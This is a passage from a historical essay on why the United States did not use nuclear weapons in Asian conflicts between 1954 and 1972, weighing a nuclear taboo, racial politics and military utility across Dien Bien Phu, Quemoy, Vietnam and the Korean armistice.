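Georges Bidault, the French foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Dulles took him aside in Paris in the last week of April and asked whether France would like two atomic bombs. Bidault said he declined because the bombs would have endangered the French troops more than the Viet Minh already did. When American diplomats asked Dulles about the alleged offer that summer, he called the story incredible, since the law forbade giving nuclear weapons to another country. The American ambassador in Paris blamed a misunderstanding,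 the language barrier and Bidault's overwrought state.

No American record of an offer has come to light, and Bidault could easily have misunderstood Dulles. At a NATO meeting in Paris that same week, Dulles had argued that the alliance should treat atomic weapons as conventional ones, and Bidault may have taken this general doctrine for a specific proposal. But the idea was less incredible than Dulles claimed. Beigel recounts that Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, asked the president a few days later about a "loan" of an atomic weapon to the French. Eisenhower reportedly thought that high explosives and napalm would probably work as well in that jungle, but that the United States might offer the French some atomic weapons anyway.

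### "Those awful things"

Many historians have quoted a very different answer to Cutler. According to Stephen Ambrose's biography of Eisenhower, the president exclaimed that Cutler and his colleagues must be crazy, and that the United States could not use "those awful things against Asians for the second time in less than ten years". If Eisenhower said this, it is among the strongest expressions of the nuclear taboo by any president, and the only famous one that refers to race.

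Ambrose cited an interview with Eisenhower as his source. Timothy Rives, the deputy director of the Eisenhower Library, checked the former president's records and reported his findings in History News Network's *Ambrose and Eisenhower* (2010). The records show three meetings between the two men: a 35-minute introduction in 1964, a photography session in 1966 and an appointment of about an hour in 1967. Ambrose was never alone with Eisenhower at these meetings, and he had requested the 1967 appointment to discuss the Second World War. A telephone call in August 1966 could have lasted nearly two hours, but Ambrose's letter of thanks shows that they discussed his review of a book on the fall of Berlin.

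In History News Network's *Ambrose on Eisenhower*, the historian Ira Chernus reports finding no other evidence for the remark, and no similar statement by Eisenhower in any document he could locate. He accepts that Eisenhower may have said it, but the words are out of character for a president who repeatedly said he was ready to use nuclear weapons, and they do not fit the practical comparison with napalm that Beigel describes. Historians should not rely on the quotation as evidence of Eisenhower's beliefs.

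Chernus prefers the judgment of John Lewis Gaddis, who attributed non-use in Indochina to "circumstance, not any principled opposition". Chernus thinks the main circumstance was the reluctance of the European allies, especially Britain.

Other Americans did have the thought expressed in the doubtful quotation. In an interview collected by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, a former official recalled talk of nuclear contingency plans for Dien Bien Phu. He thought the bombs would probably have wiped out the French along with the Vietnamese, and that politically this would have been a second use "by Americans against Asians". He was speaking long afterwards, but American diplomats had been making the same political point since 1950.

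### Asian opinion and the Lucky Dragon

In a November 1950 memorandum, John Emmerson, a Japan specialist at the State Department, wrote that the world saw the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster". He warned that if the next one also fell on Asians, revulsion would spread across Asia and undo American efforts to win its people over. Later that month, after Truman's press conference, a Saudi diplomat at the United Nations told the Americans that Asians would see an atomic attack as an act of the white race against the coloured races.

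These warnings are central to *After Hiroshima* (Jones, 2010), a history of American nuclear policy in Asia from 1945 to 1965. Jones shows that American officials believed Asians would take a second nuclear attack as a sign of "white superiority". The United States was competing with China and the Soviet Union for the friendship of peoples who had just escaped European rule or were still fighting it. Many of them already suspected that Americans had dropped the bomb on Japan because the Japanese were not white.

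An accident in 1954 made the problem much worse. On 1 March the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion reached 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the bomb's designers expected, and scattered fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crewmen fell ill, and the radio operator died in September. Japanese shoppers stopped buying tuna, and more than 30 million people eventually signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing on 2 April.

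During the siege of Dien Bien Phu, while the Pentagon group was working out how many bombs would save the French, newspapers across Asia were reporting on fishermen with radiation burns. At the end of March, Dulles complained by telephone to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that a "wave of hysteria" was driving allies away.

### Quemoy and Matsu, 1954–55

China's defeated Nationalist government had retreated to Taiwan in 1949 but still held Quemoy and Matsu, two groups of small islands within a few miles of the mainland. In September 1954 Communist artillery began shelling Quemoy. Most of the Joint Chiefs wanted to help defend the islands and to bomb the mainland if necessary, but Ridgway, by then army chief of staff, disagreed. Eisenhower told them that such a war would not stay limited as Korea had, and that they were talking about going to the threshold of a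 third world war.

According to a policy study in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, China and Japan*, trying to overthrow the Chinese government would mean heavy casualties, might use up a significant part of the atomic stockpile and would almost certainly split the American alliance. The study also predicted that the Soviet Union would intervene.

In early March 1955 Dulles returned from Asia convinced that holding Quemoy and Matsu would require atomic weapons. Eisenhower agreed, and on 10 March Dulles told the National Security Council that the government urgently needed to prepare the public for their use. Six days later Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on strictly military targets "exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

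In private he was more cautious. On 11 March he had told his advisers that the United States should first help the Nationalists defend themselves, then intervene with conventional weapons if it had to, and turn to atomic weapons only at the end. This was partly because the treaties to rearm West Germany had not yet been fully ratified, and an atomic war over some small islands might have wrecked them. American intelligence agencies also predicted that week that most of the world would be shocked if the United States used nuclear weapons on China, and that non-communist Asians would be extremely critical.

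In April the governments of 29 Asian and African countries met at Bandung, in Indonesia. Most of them had recently been colonies or under strong foreign influence, and the final communiqué condemned racial discrimination and colonialism. It also called for a ban on producing, testing and using nuclear weapons. Some of the delegations were friendly to Washington, so the Americans could not dismiss the demand as Soviet propaganda. On 23 April Zhou Enlai, China's premier, used the conference to offer talks with the United States, and the shelling died down soon afterwards. (Whether American threats had any part in this is disputed.)

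### The return to Quemoy, 1958

Written American policy became no more restrained after the first crisis. NSC 5602/1, a 1956 successor to NSC 162/2, called for integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal and using them in wars short of general war as the president authorised (The President and the Bomb, *NSC 5602/1 Basic National Security Policy*). Tannenwald quotes Radford predicting that year that people everywhere would accept nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. In 1957 Dulles still thought tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably count as conventional one day.

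China began a much heavier bombardment of Quemoy on 23 August 1958 and for a time cut the garrison off from supplies. The fullest account of the American response is *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis*, a classified study by Morton Halperin that became public in full only in 2021. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to begin by dropping nuclear bombs of 10 to 15 kilotons on airfields near the coast. If that did not break the blockade, he saw no alternative to nuclear strikes deep into China, as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, and said the United States would have to accept this if its policy was to defend the islands.

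Ten days before the bombardment, Gerard Smith, the State Department's head of policy planning, had warned that he expected such plans to cause millions of civilian casualties before the fighting ended. The plans' "low-yield" weapons included bombs as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and some of the targets were in very densely populated areas around Shanghai, Nanjing and Guangzhou.

Eisenhower ruled that American forces must at first use only conventional weapons. This upset the air force, whose plans assumed nuclear strikes from the start. On 2 September Dulles said there was no use in having a lot of weapons and never being able to use them. But two days later, in a paper he gave Eisenhower, he predicted strong popular revulsion against the United States, "particularly intense in Asia" and most harmful in Japan. The revulsion might pass, he thought, if the explosions were small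 and killed few civilians. Nobody could be sure of keeping them small, however, and the United States would have to accept some risk of general war. On 19 September Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised to answer an atomic attack on China in kind.

Conventional means were enough. American warships escorted supply convoys to within three miles of Quemoy, and Nationalist pilots with new American air-to-air missiles shot down Chinese fighters. China suspended the bombardment in early October. In Taipei that month, Dulles warned Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, that atomic explosions strong enough to destroy the guns opposite Quemoy would also spread fallout that could kill the island's defenders.

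Eisenhower had several good reasons to hold back in 1958, and the records do not show that he would have held back without them. Still, he saved the atomic bomb for last among the weapons he was willing to use, and he would have had no reason to do so if he had really thought of it as no different from a bullet.

### Racism, or what it cost

American officials in these years wrote about race mainly as a diplomatic problem. Emmerson worried about losing influence in Asia, NSC 162/2 included racial feelings among the obstacles to American leadership, and Dulles expected the greatest harm in Japan, where the United States had important bases. In Tannenwald's terms this was the weaker kind of taboo talk, because the officials were reporting what they thought other people believed and seldom asked whether those people were right.

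Officials who argued against using nuclear weapons on practical grounds may also have had moral objections. When the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court in 1952 to strike down racial segregation in American schools, it argued both that segregation was unconstitutional and that it supplied material for communist propaganda. A diplomat trying to persuade generals in a secret memorandum had even more reason to leave out moral arguments. But such private convictions are hard to document, and without Ambrose's quotation there is very little evidence that Eisenhower held them.

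American plans for Europe complicate the accusation of racism. In December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy that assumed early and heavy use of nuclear weapons against a Soviet attack, much of it in Europe, so American planners were willing to kill large numbers of white people. But that plan was for a world war. The limited wars in which Americans discussed using a few atomic bombs against an enemy who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons were all in Asia, and Asian governments had noticed this pattern.

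Jones argues that American sensitivity to these racial suspicions helps explain why Washington moved away from threatening massive nuclear retaliation in Asia and towards forces that could fight without nuclear weapons. If he is right, Asian opinion both discouraged atomic strikes in particular crises and gave the United States a reason to pay for the conventional forces that Eisenhower had hoped nuclear weapons would replace.

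## The Vietnam War under Johnson and Nixon, 1964–1972

In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson sent the first large American combat units to South Vietnam. Its government was losing to communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, and to North Vietnam, which backed them. The war killed 58,000 Americans and an estimated 3.6 million Vietnamese, and the United States lost it without using a nuclear weapon.

Nuclear weapons had been scarce in 1950, but they no longer were by the Vietnam War. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, a draft book chapter, reports that at the start of 1963 the United States kept about 2,400 of them on Guam, Okinawa and Taiwan and in the Philippines. The number on land in the Pacific peaked at about 3,200 in mid-1967, and aircraft carriers had more. None were in Vietnam, though the marines who landed at Da Nang in 1965 brought howitzers that could fire nuclear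 shells. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but neighbouring China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If China entered the war, American plans called for Strategic Air Command to strike targets there with nuclear weapons, conventional ones or both.

### What Johnson's advisers said in 1964

American generals mostly considered using nuclear weapons in a larger war, in which a Chinese army would march south as it had in Korea. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs wrote that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop such an army. One of their working groups added that no responsible person proposed to fight another war like Korea, and that the possible use of nuclear weapons was "why we spend billions to have them". General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that year, was more selective, and opposed using them on supply lines but would have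 used them to save a force from destruction.

In April Secretary of State Dean Rusk visited Asia. Chiang Kai-shek told him passionately that a nuclear war there would be wrong, and Rusk repeated this in Washington for months as proof of what Asians thought. Chiang also had a practical reason to oppose one, because China would probably have retaliated against Taiwan. South Vietnam's leader, General Nguyen Khanh, told Rusk on the same trip that the Americans could use anything they wanted against China, but Rusk was apparently more impressed by Chiang's view, which he already shared.

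The question came up again in November, when officials were choosing a strategy for the war. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said he could not imagine a case in which they would consider using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, thought there might be pressure to consider it. The officials moved on without settling the question. In December Johnson approved a plan without the wording the chiefs wanted, which would have committed him in advance to the full range of military action.

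Eisenhower, whom Johnson consulted in February 1965, had no such hesitation. He said that if China entered the war, the United States should use nuclear weapons on Chinese troops and depots if necessary, and should not feel bound by the "gentleman's agreement" of the Korean War.

In May 1964 Senator Barry Goldwater, who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, suggested using low-yield atomic weapons to strip the leaves from trees along South Vietnam's borders. Johnson answered in a campaign speech that September, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He said that no nation had used one for 19 "peril-filled years", and that doing so now would start a series of blows and counterblows that nobody could foresee. The speech helped him win the election, though Bundy later insisted that Johnson also meant it. Johnson appealed to precedent and the danger of escalation,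 so the speech is better evidence for a tradition of non-use than for a belief that the weapon was wrong in itself.

### Breaking a "20-year taboo"

George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed the growing American commitment to Vietnam. In a memorandum of October 1964, he predicted that a ground war with China would bring heavy pressure to use tactical nuclear weapons. He thought Americans would not accept the frustrations of the Korean War a second time, and the government could no longer say that it lacked suitable warheads.

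Ball gave more than a dozen paragraphs to the political damage. He thought ordinary people would see no difference between a tactical weapon and a strategic one. Even a single explosion, he argued, would shock Japan and "the nonwhite nations on every continent", and would expose the United States to the charge that it used the bomb only on nonwhite people. It would also free the Soviet Union from the inhibitions world opinion had imposed on it. Separately, he warned that the Soviet Union could not stand by while the United States used nuclear weapons on China.

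Tannenwald seems right to read the memorandum as evidence that Ball valued the norm itself because he thought the balance between the superpowers depended partly on everyone expecting restraint. But Ball was trying to keep the country out of a war, so he had a strong reason to describe the consequences as darkly as he could. Like Schelling, he was also defending a norm that protected the United States, whether or not it was moral.

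CIA analysts, who had less of a stake in the argument, made a similar prediction in *Use of Nuclear Weapons in the Vietnam War* (1966), written for the agency's director. They said American nuclear use would be "one of the most important events of modern history". They expected intense agitation in Japan, which would probably lead to limits on what American forces could do there. World reactions would depend partly on the targets and circumstances, but almost regardless of these there would be a "widespread and fundamental" revulsion that the United States had broken a "20-year taboo". The estimate implied that the world was unlikely to get over a few small explosions, as Dulles had hoped in 1958 that it might.

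Samuel Cohen met the same objection in person. He was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military, and in 1965 he described some imaginary weapons to planners at the State Department. In one, a small nuclear explosion over the battlefield would drive metal projectiles into the enemy, so that only conventional effects reached the ground. The planners unanimously opposed it. They also rejected his next proposal, a giant cannon that would use nuclear explosions inside the United States to fire conventional explosives hundreds of miles.

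If Cohen remembered the meeting accurately, his audience objected to setting off any nuclear explosion in war, rather than to radiation or civilian deaths, since neither weapon would have caused more of either than ordinary shells. The story comes only from Cohen, who felt that officials had shut him out for his views. It also fits Schelling's convention as well as it fits a taboo, because a planner who wants to preserve a clear line has to refuse the cannon too.

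### The JASON study

In the spring of 1966, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a high-ranking Pentagon official remark that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson was a member of JASON, a group of about forty scientists who met each summer to work on problems for the Pentagon. He later told Web of Stories that the official was General Maxwell Taylor, and that he did not know whether Taylor was serious. The remark may have been a joke, since Taylor had been more doubtful than other generals about the need for nuclear weapons.

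Dyson and three colleagues, Steven Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, got the Pentagon's permission to study the use of tactical nuclear weapons in the war. Their classified report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), is dated March 1967, but Weinberg later concluded that they must have done the work in the summer of 1966. They considered only attacks on military targets inside the war zone that spared civilians as far as practicable, and they began by assuming that nobody would respond with nuclear weapons.

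The first difficulty was finding enemy troops. In army war games with large battles in the open, each nuclear strike caused about 100 enemy casualties, and defeating an army that fought this way would have taken several hundred strikes. But the North Vietnamese moved in small groups under the trees. In one American exercise, a reconnaissance plane made eight flights over targets that included an infantry company and a missile site, and its crew found none of them. MacArthur's researchers had run into the same problem at Taechon. The Viet Cong's two main base areas covered about 1,000 square miles each, so ground patrols would have had to locate the camps and tunnels first. Fallout from attacks on the tunnels would have drifted towards Saigon or Cambodia, depending on the wind.

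Fixed targets were more promising. The scientists called airfields "ideal" targets and thought nuclear weapons would quickly close the ten that still worked in North Vietnam. Bridges were also good targets, though a new guided bomb with conventional explosives might do almost as well. Several hundred 100-kiloton weapons could block the mountain passes by blowing down trees across them. But the scientists guessed that one man could clear about ten feet of trail a day, so 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails within a month or two. More bombs would achieve little after that because the trees would already be down.

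They also calculated whether fallout could close a border. The depth of the contaminated strip did not affect the dose, because a deeper strip takes longer to cross but spreads the same fallout more thinly. They estimated that a man walking at three miles an hour through two-week-old fallout would receive a radiation dose of 800 × Y/L rem, where Y is the fission yield in megatons and L is the length of the front in miles. A dose of 40 rem would do him no noticeable harm, so a useful barrier would need at least one megaton for every 20 miles, renewed every two weeks, or 130 megatons a year for a 100-mile front. Over the same year, civilians living 200 miles downwind would receive about 400 rem, which could kill them.

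Dyson and colleagues estimated how many nuclear weapons a full campaign would need from the scale of Rolling Thunder, the conventional bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965. A RAND study had found that one nuclear weapon did about as much damage as 12 conventional attack flights. At that rate, matching the first year's flights would have taken 2,400 nuclear weapons. Without a 37-day pause in the bombing, the number would have been closer to 3,000, almost as many as the United States kept on land in the whole Pacific. Even after such a campaign, men carrying supplies on bicycles and on their backs could have kept the Viet Cong supplied at a lower level.

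Some earlier war games had made nuclear weapons look far more effective. In a 1961 RAND game, the American side used 208 of them and killed 140,000 soldiers in 30 days. The scientists thought such estimates were about ten times too high, mainly because the players had moved 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days as if there were no risk of bombing. They accepted that a Chinese army moving in one mass would be very vulnerable, but thought it more likely that two or three hundred thousand Chinese soldiers would come south in small groups and keep under cover. They expected a longer game to end in stalemate.

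The second half of the report dropped the assumption that only the United States would use nuclear weapons. American forces were crowded into 14 bases with about 70 target areas. If the Soviet Union supplied the Viet Cong with about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, a coordinated attack could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam, and even a few explosions would cause very heavy casualties. The guerrillas were much less vulnerable because they were scattered in the forest. Other insurgents might also try to get such weapons once they had seen them work.

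This warning about retaliation was the weakest part of the report. The scientists conceded that the known Soviet tactical weapons were too heavy for guerrillas to handle easily, and Tannenwald doubts that Moscow, which guarded its warheads closely, would have given any away. Their survey of American options was also incomplete. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966*, they looked mostly at bombs dropped from aircraft and do not seem to have considered nuclear artillery shells.

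Near the end, the authors briefly discussed politics. They thought the most serious long-range effect would probably be crossing the nuclear threshold, and that the political results would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

All four men found nuclear weapons morally objectionable. Weinberg later explained that his objections were ethical and political, but he thought he could probably make the case on "hard-boiled" military grounds, which the Pentagon would take more seriously. A historian who had only the report would count it as evidence that military utility explained American restraint, even though the men wrote it out of moral conviction. Their motive does not make the analysis wrong, and some of its best evidence came from the army's own exercises.

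It probably changed few minds. McNamara did not remember being briefed on it, though he may have been, and said he was already totally opposed to using nuclear weapons. In May 1967 the Joint Chiefs told him that winning the war might require invading North Vietnam and "quite possibly" using nuclear weapons in southern China.

### Fracture Jaw

In January 1968, 15,000 to 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded about 6,000 marines at Khe Sanh, a base in the far north of South Vietnam. Johnson feared the base would become his Dien Bien Phu. The surrounding hills were nearly uninhabited, so a nuclear weapon there might have killed few civilians.

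Milonopoulos (2018), in *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons*, uses papers from Johnson's presidential library to trace the next two weeks. On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide on the National Security Council staff, warned Wheeler that if the situation at Khe Sanh became desperate, somebody would raise the question of using tactical nuclear weapons. Wheeler asked the commanders in the Pacific whether there were suitable targets. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the head of Pacific Command, replied that he thought the use of nuclear weapons was very unlikely, but that a secret group on Okinawa was already planning for it under the code name Fracture Jaw.

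Johnson apparently did not know. On 2 February Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, advised him to tell Wheeler it was his duty to keep the chiefs from raising the nuclear issue. Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening. Wheeler replied with a message from General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, who did not expect to need nuclear weapons but called them "active candidates for employment" if the situation changed dramatically. (Tannenwald attributes these words to Wheeler.) The next day Rostow apologised to the president for letting his staff raise the matter.

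The planners on Okinawa carried on anyway, and on 7 February Sharp found their plan sound. On 9 February Senator Eugene McCarthy, who was challenging Johnson for the Democratic nomination, said in an interview that he knew of demands to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Westmoreland approved his own part of the plan the next day. Johnson was furious when he learned how far the work had gone. Within hours of Westmoreland's approval, Wheeler told Sharp not to send any plans to Washington unless the chiefs asked for them or a critical situation arose. On 12 February Sharp ordered Westmoreland to stop all planning and make sure nobody ever spoke of it.

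Tannenwald overstates the case when she calls this a taboo in the full sense because officials were not allowed even to study the option. Pacific Command had kept plans for nuclear war with China for years, and the White House had not forbidden them. A leak in an election year, in the middle of a siege, is enough to explain Johnson's anger. According to Task & Purpose, which cites a 2018 *New York Times* report, he stopped the plan because he feared "a wider war".

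Johnson's efforts to avoid having to decide whether to use nuclear weapons are more telling. He repeatedly asked the generals whether they had enough conventional forces, and Rostow proposed offering Westmoreland another division so that nobody would ask the president for nuclear weapons. Johnson also released a secret type of fragmentation shell for use. B-52s eventually dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs on a battlefield of five square miles. That weight is more than six times the TNT equivalent of the Hiroshima bomb, although much of it was steel casing.

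The base held, so Johnson never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The chiefs had refused to promise that it would hold in bad weather, when aircraft could give less support, and Wheeler told a Senate subcommittee that they would recommend nuclear weapons if necessary. Johnson's advisers later said he had decided by 1964 never to use them first, except perhaps against an overwhelming Soviet attack in Europe. Westmoreland wrote in his memoirs that he still thought a few small nuclear weapons, or even the threat of them, might have ended the war quickly.

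### Duck Hook and the October alert

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. He believed that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had ended the Korean War and expected similar threats to work on Hanoi. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had made his name with a 1957 book in favour of limited nuclear war.

In February the chiefs sent Kissinger a list of five ways to increase the pressure on North Vietnam. The last was "technical escalation", which meant atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The chiefs warned that it would provoke strong reactions in Congress, among the public and in Japan. Kissinger thought the plans were well conceived but too risky in the political climate of the time.

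That summer he and a few aides prepared a much larger operation, code-named Duck Hook. It included heavy bombing of Hanoi and of Haiphong, the North's main port; mining of the harbours; an attack on the Red River dikes; and a ground invasion. The planners also considered destroying the passes on the Viet Cong's supply route, possibly with nuclear weapons, and a separate, even more secret study examined nuclear attacks on the railways from China.

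In late August or early September, Kissinger gathered a small group of his staff to review the military side. He told them he refused to believe that "a little fourth-rate power like North Vietnam" had no breaking point. When someone asked about nuclear weapons, he said the administration's policy was not to use them, but he did not rule out using a single device to block a railway pass to China if nothing else would work. One participant remembered that the group was in "a mild state of shock".

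It is uncertain how far the nuclear part went. One aide, Roger Morris, said he had seen nuclear targeting plans, and two scientists the government consulted about the targets advised against the idea on military and moral grounds. Other aides remembered nothing of the kind. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever planned to use nuclear weapons in any crisis. These accounts come from Tannenwald, who wrote before archivists had opened most of the Nixon papers.

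To support his threats of a dramatic escalation, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces around the world on alert from 13 October. It was one of the largest secret military operations in American history. Since the purpose was to make a threat believable, the alert is poor evidence that he was about to use a nuclear weapon in Vietnam. (What the threat achieved is a separate matter.)

Nixon cancelled Duck Hook as opponents of the war prepared for mass demonstrations on 15 October and 13 to 15 November. In his memoirs he blamed the public furore. A member of Kissinger's staff recalled instead that the plan was narrowly rejected, mainly because Nixon doubted it would work. Another staff member, Lawrence Lynn, had written a scathing analysis arguing that the blockade would fail, which helped change Kissinger's mind. Secretary of State Rogers and Secretary of Defense Laird also urged Nixon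 to drop the plan because of public opposition to a bigger war.

Both explanations are probably true. But the demonstrators wanted to end the war and did not know about a secret nuclear option. They helped stop an offensive that would have been overwhelmingly conventional even if it had included a nuclear device.

### "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb"

A White House recorder taped Nixon and Kissinger discussing targets in North Vietnam on 25 April 1972, a few weeks before Nixon ordered a major escalation. Nixon wanted to destroy the dikes and asked whether people would drown. Kissinger told him that about 200,000 would. Nixon said he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger replied that this "would just be too much", and Nixon told him to think big.

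This exchange is limited evidence of Nixon's intentions. A week later, on the presidential yacht, he rejected nuclear weapons, along with an invasion and the bombing of the dikes. On 8 May he told the National Security Council that the United States was obviously not going to use nuclear weapons but should "leave it hanging over them". The tape does show that Nixon could mention the bomb without embarrassment, and that Kissinger's first answer was to reject the idea.

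Nixon gave different reasons for his restraint. In his memoirs he wrote with regret that an uproar at home and abroad would have damaged American foreign policy "on all fronts", including his attempts to improve relations with Moscow and Beijing. In 1985 he told *Time* magazine that he had rejected both the bomb and the attack on the dikes because the targets were not military. The second reason is hard to believe, because on 5 May 1972 he had told Kissinger that he did not "give a damn" about civilians. Kissinger had replied that he was concerned about them because he did not want the world to see Nixon as a butcher.

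Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not share the taboo but that other people's belief in it constrained him. His decisions in 1972 support her. That May he mined the harbours and extended the bombing, much as the Duck Hook plan had proposed in 1969, and accepted the protests that followed, but he still treated nuclear weapons as out of the question. General opposition to the war cannot explain why he was willing to escalate by conventional means but not with nuclear weapons. Doubts about what nuclear weapons would achieve might explain it.

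### Would utility and escalation have been enough?

A sceptic can explain most of this record without a taboo. The generals wanted nuclear weapons mainly in case a Chinese army entered the war, and none did. In the spring of 1965 Zhou Enlai let Washington know that China would stay out if the Americans did not invade the North, attack China or bomb the Red River dikes. Johnson kept within those limits because he feared Chinese or Soviet intervention, and so avoided the war his commanders had made nuclear plans for. The war he did fight offered few targets worth a nuclear weapon. Paul also gives weight to the danger of a wider war.

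Tannenwald answers that American officials disagreed sharply about that danger and often accepted it. In February 1965 McGeorge Bundy wrote to a senator that the administration was willing to risk war with China. He later recalled that fear of nuclear retaliation by Moscow or Beijing had mattered "very little, if at all". He also thought nuclear weapons could have destroyed the North's ports, railways and airfields, possibly with fewer deaths than in the war as the Americans fought it.

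Bundy's point about targets is sound, and the JASON scientists agreed with part of it. But closing ports and airfields might not have won the war, and Tannenwald is inconsistent on whether the bomb could have done so. She calls tactical nuclear weapons "the one thing that might have won it", then finds it hard to see how they could have made any difference. North Vietnam's leaders had expected a nuclear attack since August 1964. They sent women and children to the countryside, planned for millions of casualties and never considered giving up. American leaders could not have been sure of this at the time, so it is better evidence of whether the bomb would have worked than of why they did not use it.

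She also argues that the taboo made escalation more frightening. If everyone had regarded a tactical nuclear weapon as just another weapon, Moscow and Beijing would have had less reason to treat its use as a new kind of war. This is plausible, but if she can count fear of escalation as support for the taboo, it is hard to say what evidence would count against her.

The best evidence of moral revulsion comes from what McNamara and Rusk said later. At a conference in 1997, McNamara insisted that the United States had not used nuclear weapons in Vietnam because doing so was neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable, rather than because of what the world might have thought. Rusk wrote that he would never have taken part in a nuclear first strike, except possibly if the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe, and stressed that nuclear weapons would kill civilians.

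Their behaviour at the time was less consistent. In May 1964 Rusk suggested announcing that the United States would answer any attack on South Korea with nuclear weapons. In April 1965 McNamara told reporters, on condition that they not name him, that inhibitions about using such weapons were "NOT overwhelming", and withdrew the remark when it caused alarm. Both men may have been bluffing. In a memorandum of September 1967, Ginsburgh listed creating a nuclear wasteland in southern North Vietnam as one way to speed up the war, but called it "virtually unthinkable". Less than five months later he asked Wheeler about targets around Khe Sanh. Paul would expect a tradition to weaken in this way when an army is in danger.

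American public opinion leaned against using nuclear weapons, but a substantial minority supported it. In Harris polls before and after the Tet offensive, the communist attacks on South Vietnam's cities in early 1968, about 25 per cent favoured using atomic ground weapons and 55 per cent opposed it. Support reached 42 per cent in another poll. Johnson never asked his senior advisers whether the public would support him, which suggests that he had already decided.

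The same presidents imposed no comparable limit on conventional explosives. By McNamara's account, the United States dropped more bombs on Vietnam during the three years of Rolling Thunder than fell on all of Europe in the Second World War. From 1969, B-52s devastated large areas of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The amount of destruction alone therefore does not explain why nuclear weapons were unacceptable. Most of the bombing shows no sign of having been chosen as a substitute for nuclear weapons. The exception is Khe Sanh, where Johnson's staff offered the generals more conventional force so that they would not ask for nuclear weapons.

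## Nuclear threats and what they achieved without detonation

Presidents have used nuclear weapons in their diplomacy without detonating them. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans around 1960, compared this to a robber pointing a gun at someone's head. The robber is using the gun whether or not he fires it. Eisenhower and Dulles claimed to have ended the Korean War by making nuclear threats.

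Khrushchev's promise in 1958 to answer an atomic attack on China in kind was deterrence, because he wanted to prevent the attack. John F. Kennedy's demand in October 1962 that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba was compellence, which uses a threat to make an opponent change what it is already doing or give up something it has. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, and later studies support him. A government that gives in to a compellent threat has to back down publicly, while one that heeds a deterrent threat simply does nothing and can claim it never meant to act.

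### Did a nuclear threat end the Korean War?

By the spring of 1953, the negotiators at Panmunjom had settled almost everything except the return of prisoners of war. Tens of thousands of captured Chinese and North Koreans did not want to go home, and the communists insisted that all of them must. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that his government discreetly warned the other side, through India, at Panmunjom and around Taiwan, that without progress the United States would use whatever weapons it chose and might not confine the war to Korea. Dulles made a similar claim in *Life* magazine in 1956.

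The Indian channel is the best documented. On 21 May 1953 Dulles told Nehru in New Delhi that if the talks collapsed, the United States would probably fight harder, which might well extend the area of conflict. Dulles noted in his record of the conversation that he assumed Nehru would relay this, but Nehru later denied passing on any such warning. A week after that conversation, Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Molotov that rejecting the latest American terms would create a situation Washington wanted to avoid. According to the American records, neither Dulles nor Bohlen mentioned nuclear weapons.

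Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, conclude that none of the supposed channels stands up to scrutiny, and they leave Korea off their list of nuclear threats. No known Chinese record shows Mao receiving a nuclear ultimatum that spring. But he could have known without an ultimatum that the Americans might use the bomb, since Truman had publicly discussed using it in 1950.

The dates cast doubt on Eisenhower's claim. Stalin, who had encouraged China to keep fighting, died on 5 March. Two weeks later his successors approved instructions for ending the war. On 30 March, seven weeks before Dulles spoke to Nehru, Zhou Enlai made the main communist concession by proposing that prisoners who refused to go home should go to a neutral state. China also wanted to get on with its first five-year plan, and American bombing had wrecked North Korea, whose leaders had been ready to stop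 fighting for some time.

The Americans also made a concession in their final terms of 25 May. They had wanted the fighting's end to bring the immediate release of Korean prisoners who refused to return home, but they agreed to hand them to a neutral commission along with the Chinese prisoners who refused. The communists accepted most of these terms on 4 June. Chinese troops then launched some of their heaviest attacks in two years, mainly against South Korean units, before the armistice of 27 July. China would probably have been more careful if it had expected atomic bombs at any moment.

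Fear of a wider war may have sped up the final steps toward the Korean armistice. Eisenhower's advisers had agreed in May to attack China if the war had to expand, and Chinese leaders could have guessed this without being told. But the claim that a nuclear threat produced the armistice has very little support. Nixon tried to repeat the supposed success with a secret nuclear alert in October 1969, but gained nothing from Hanoi or Moscow.

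### What the threats over Quemoy and Matsu gained

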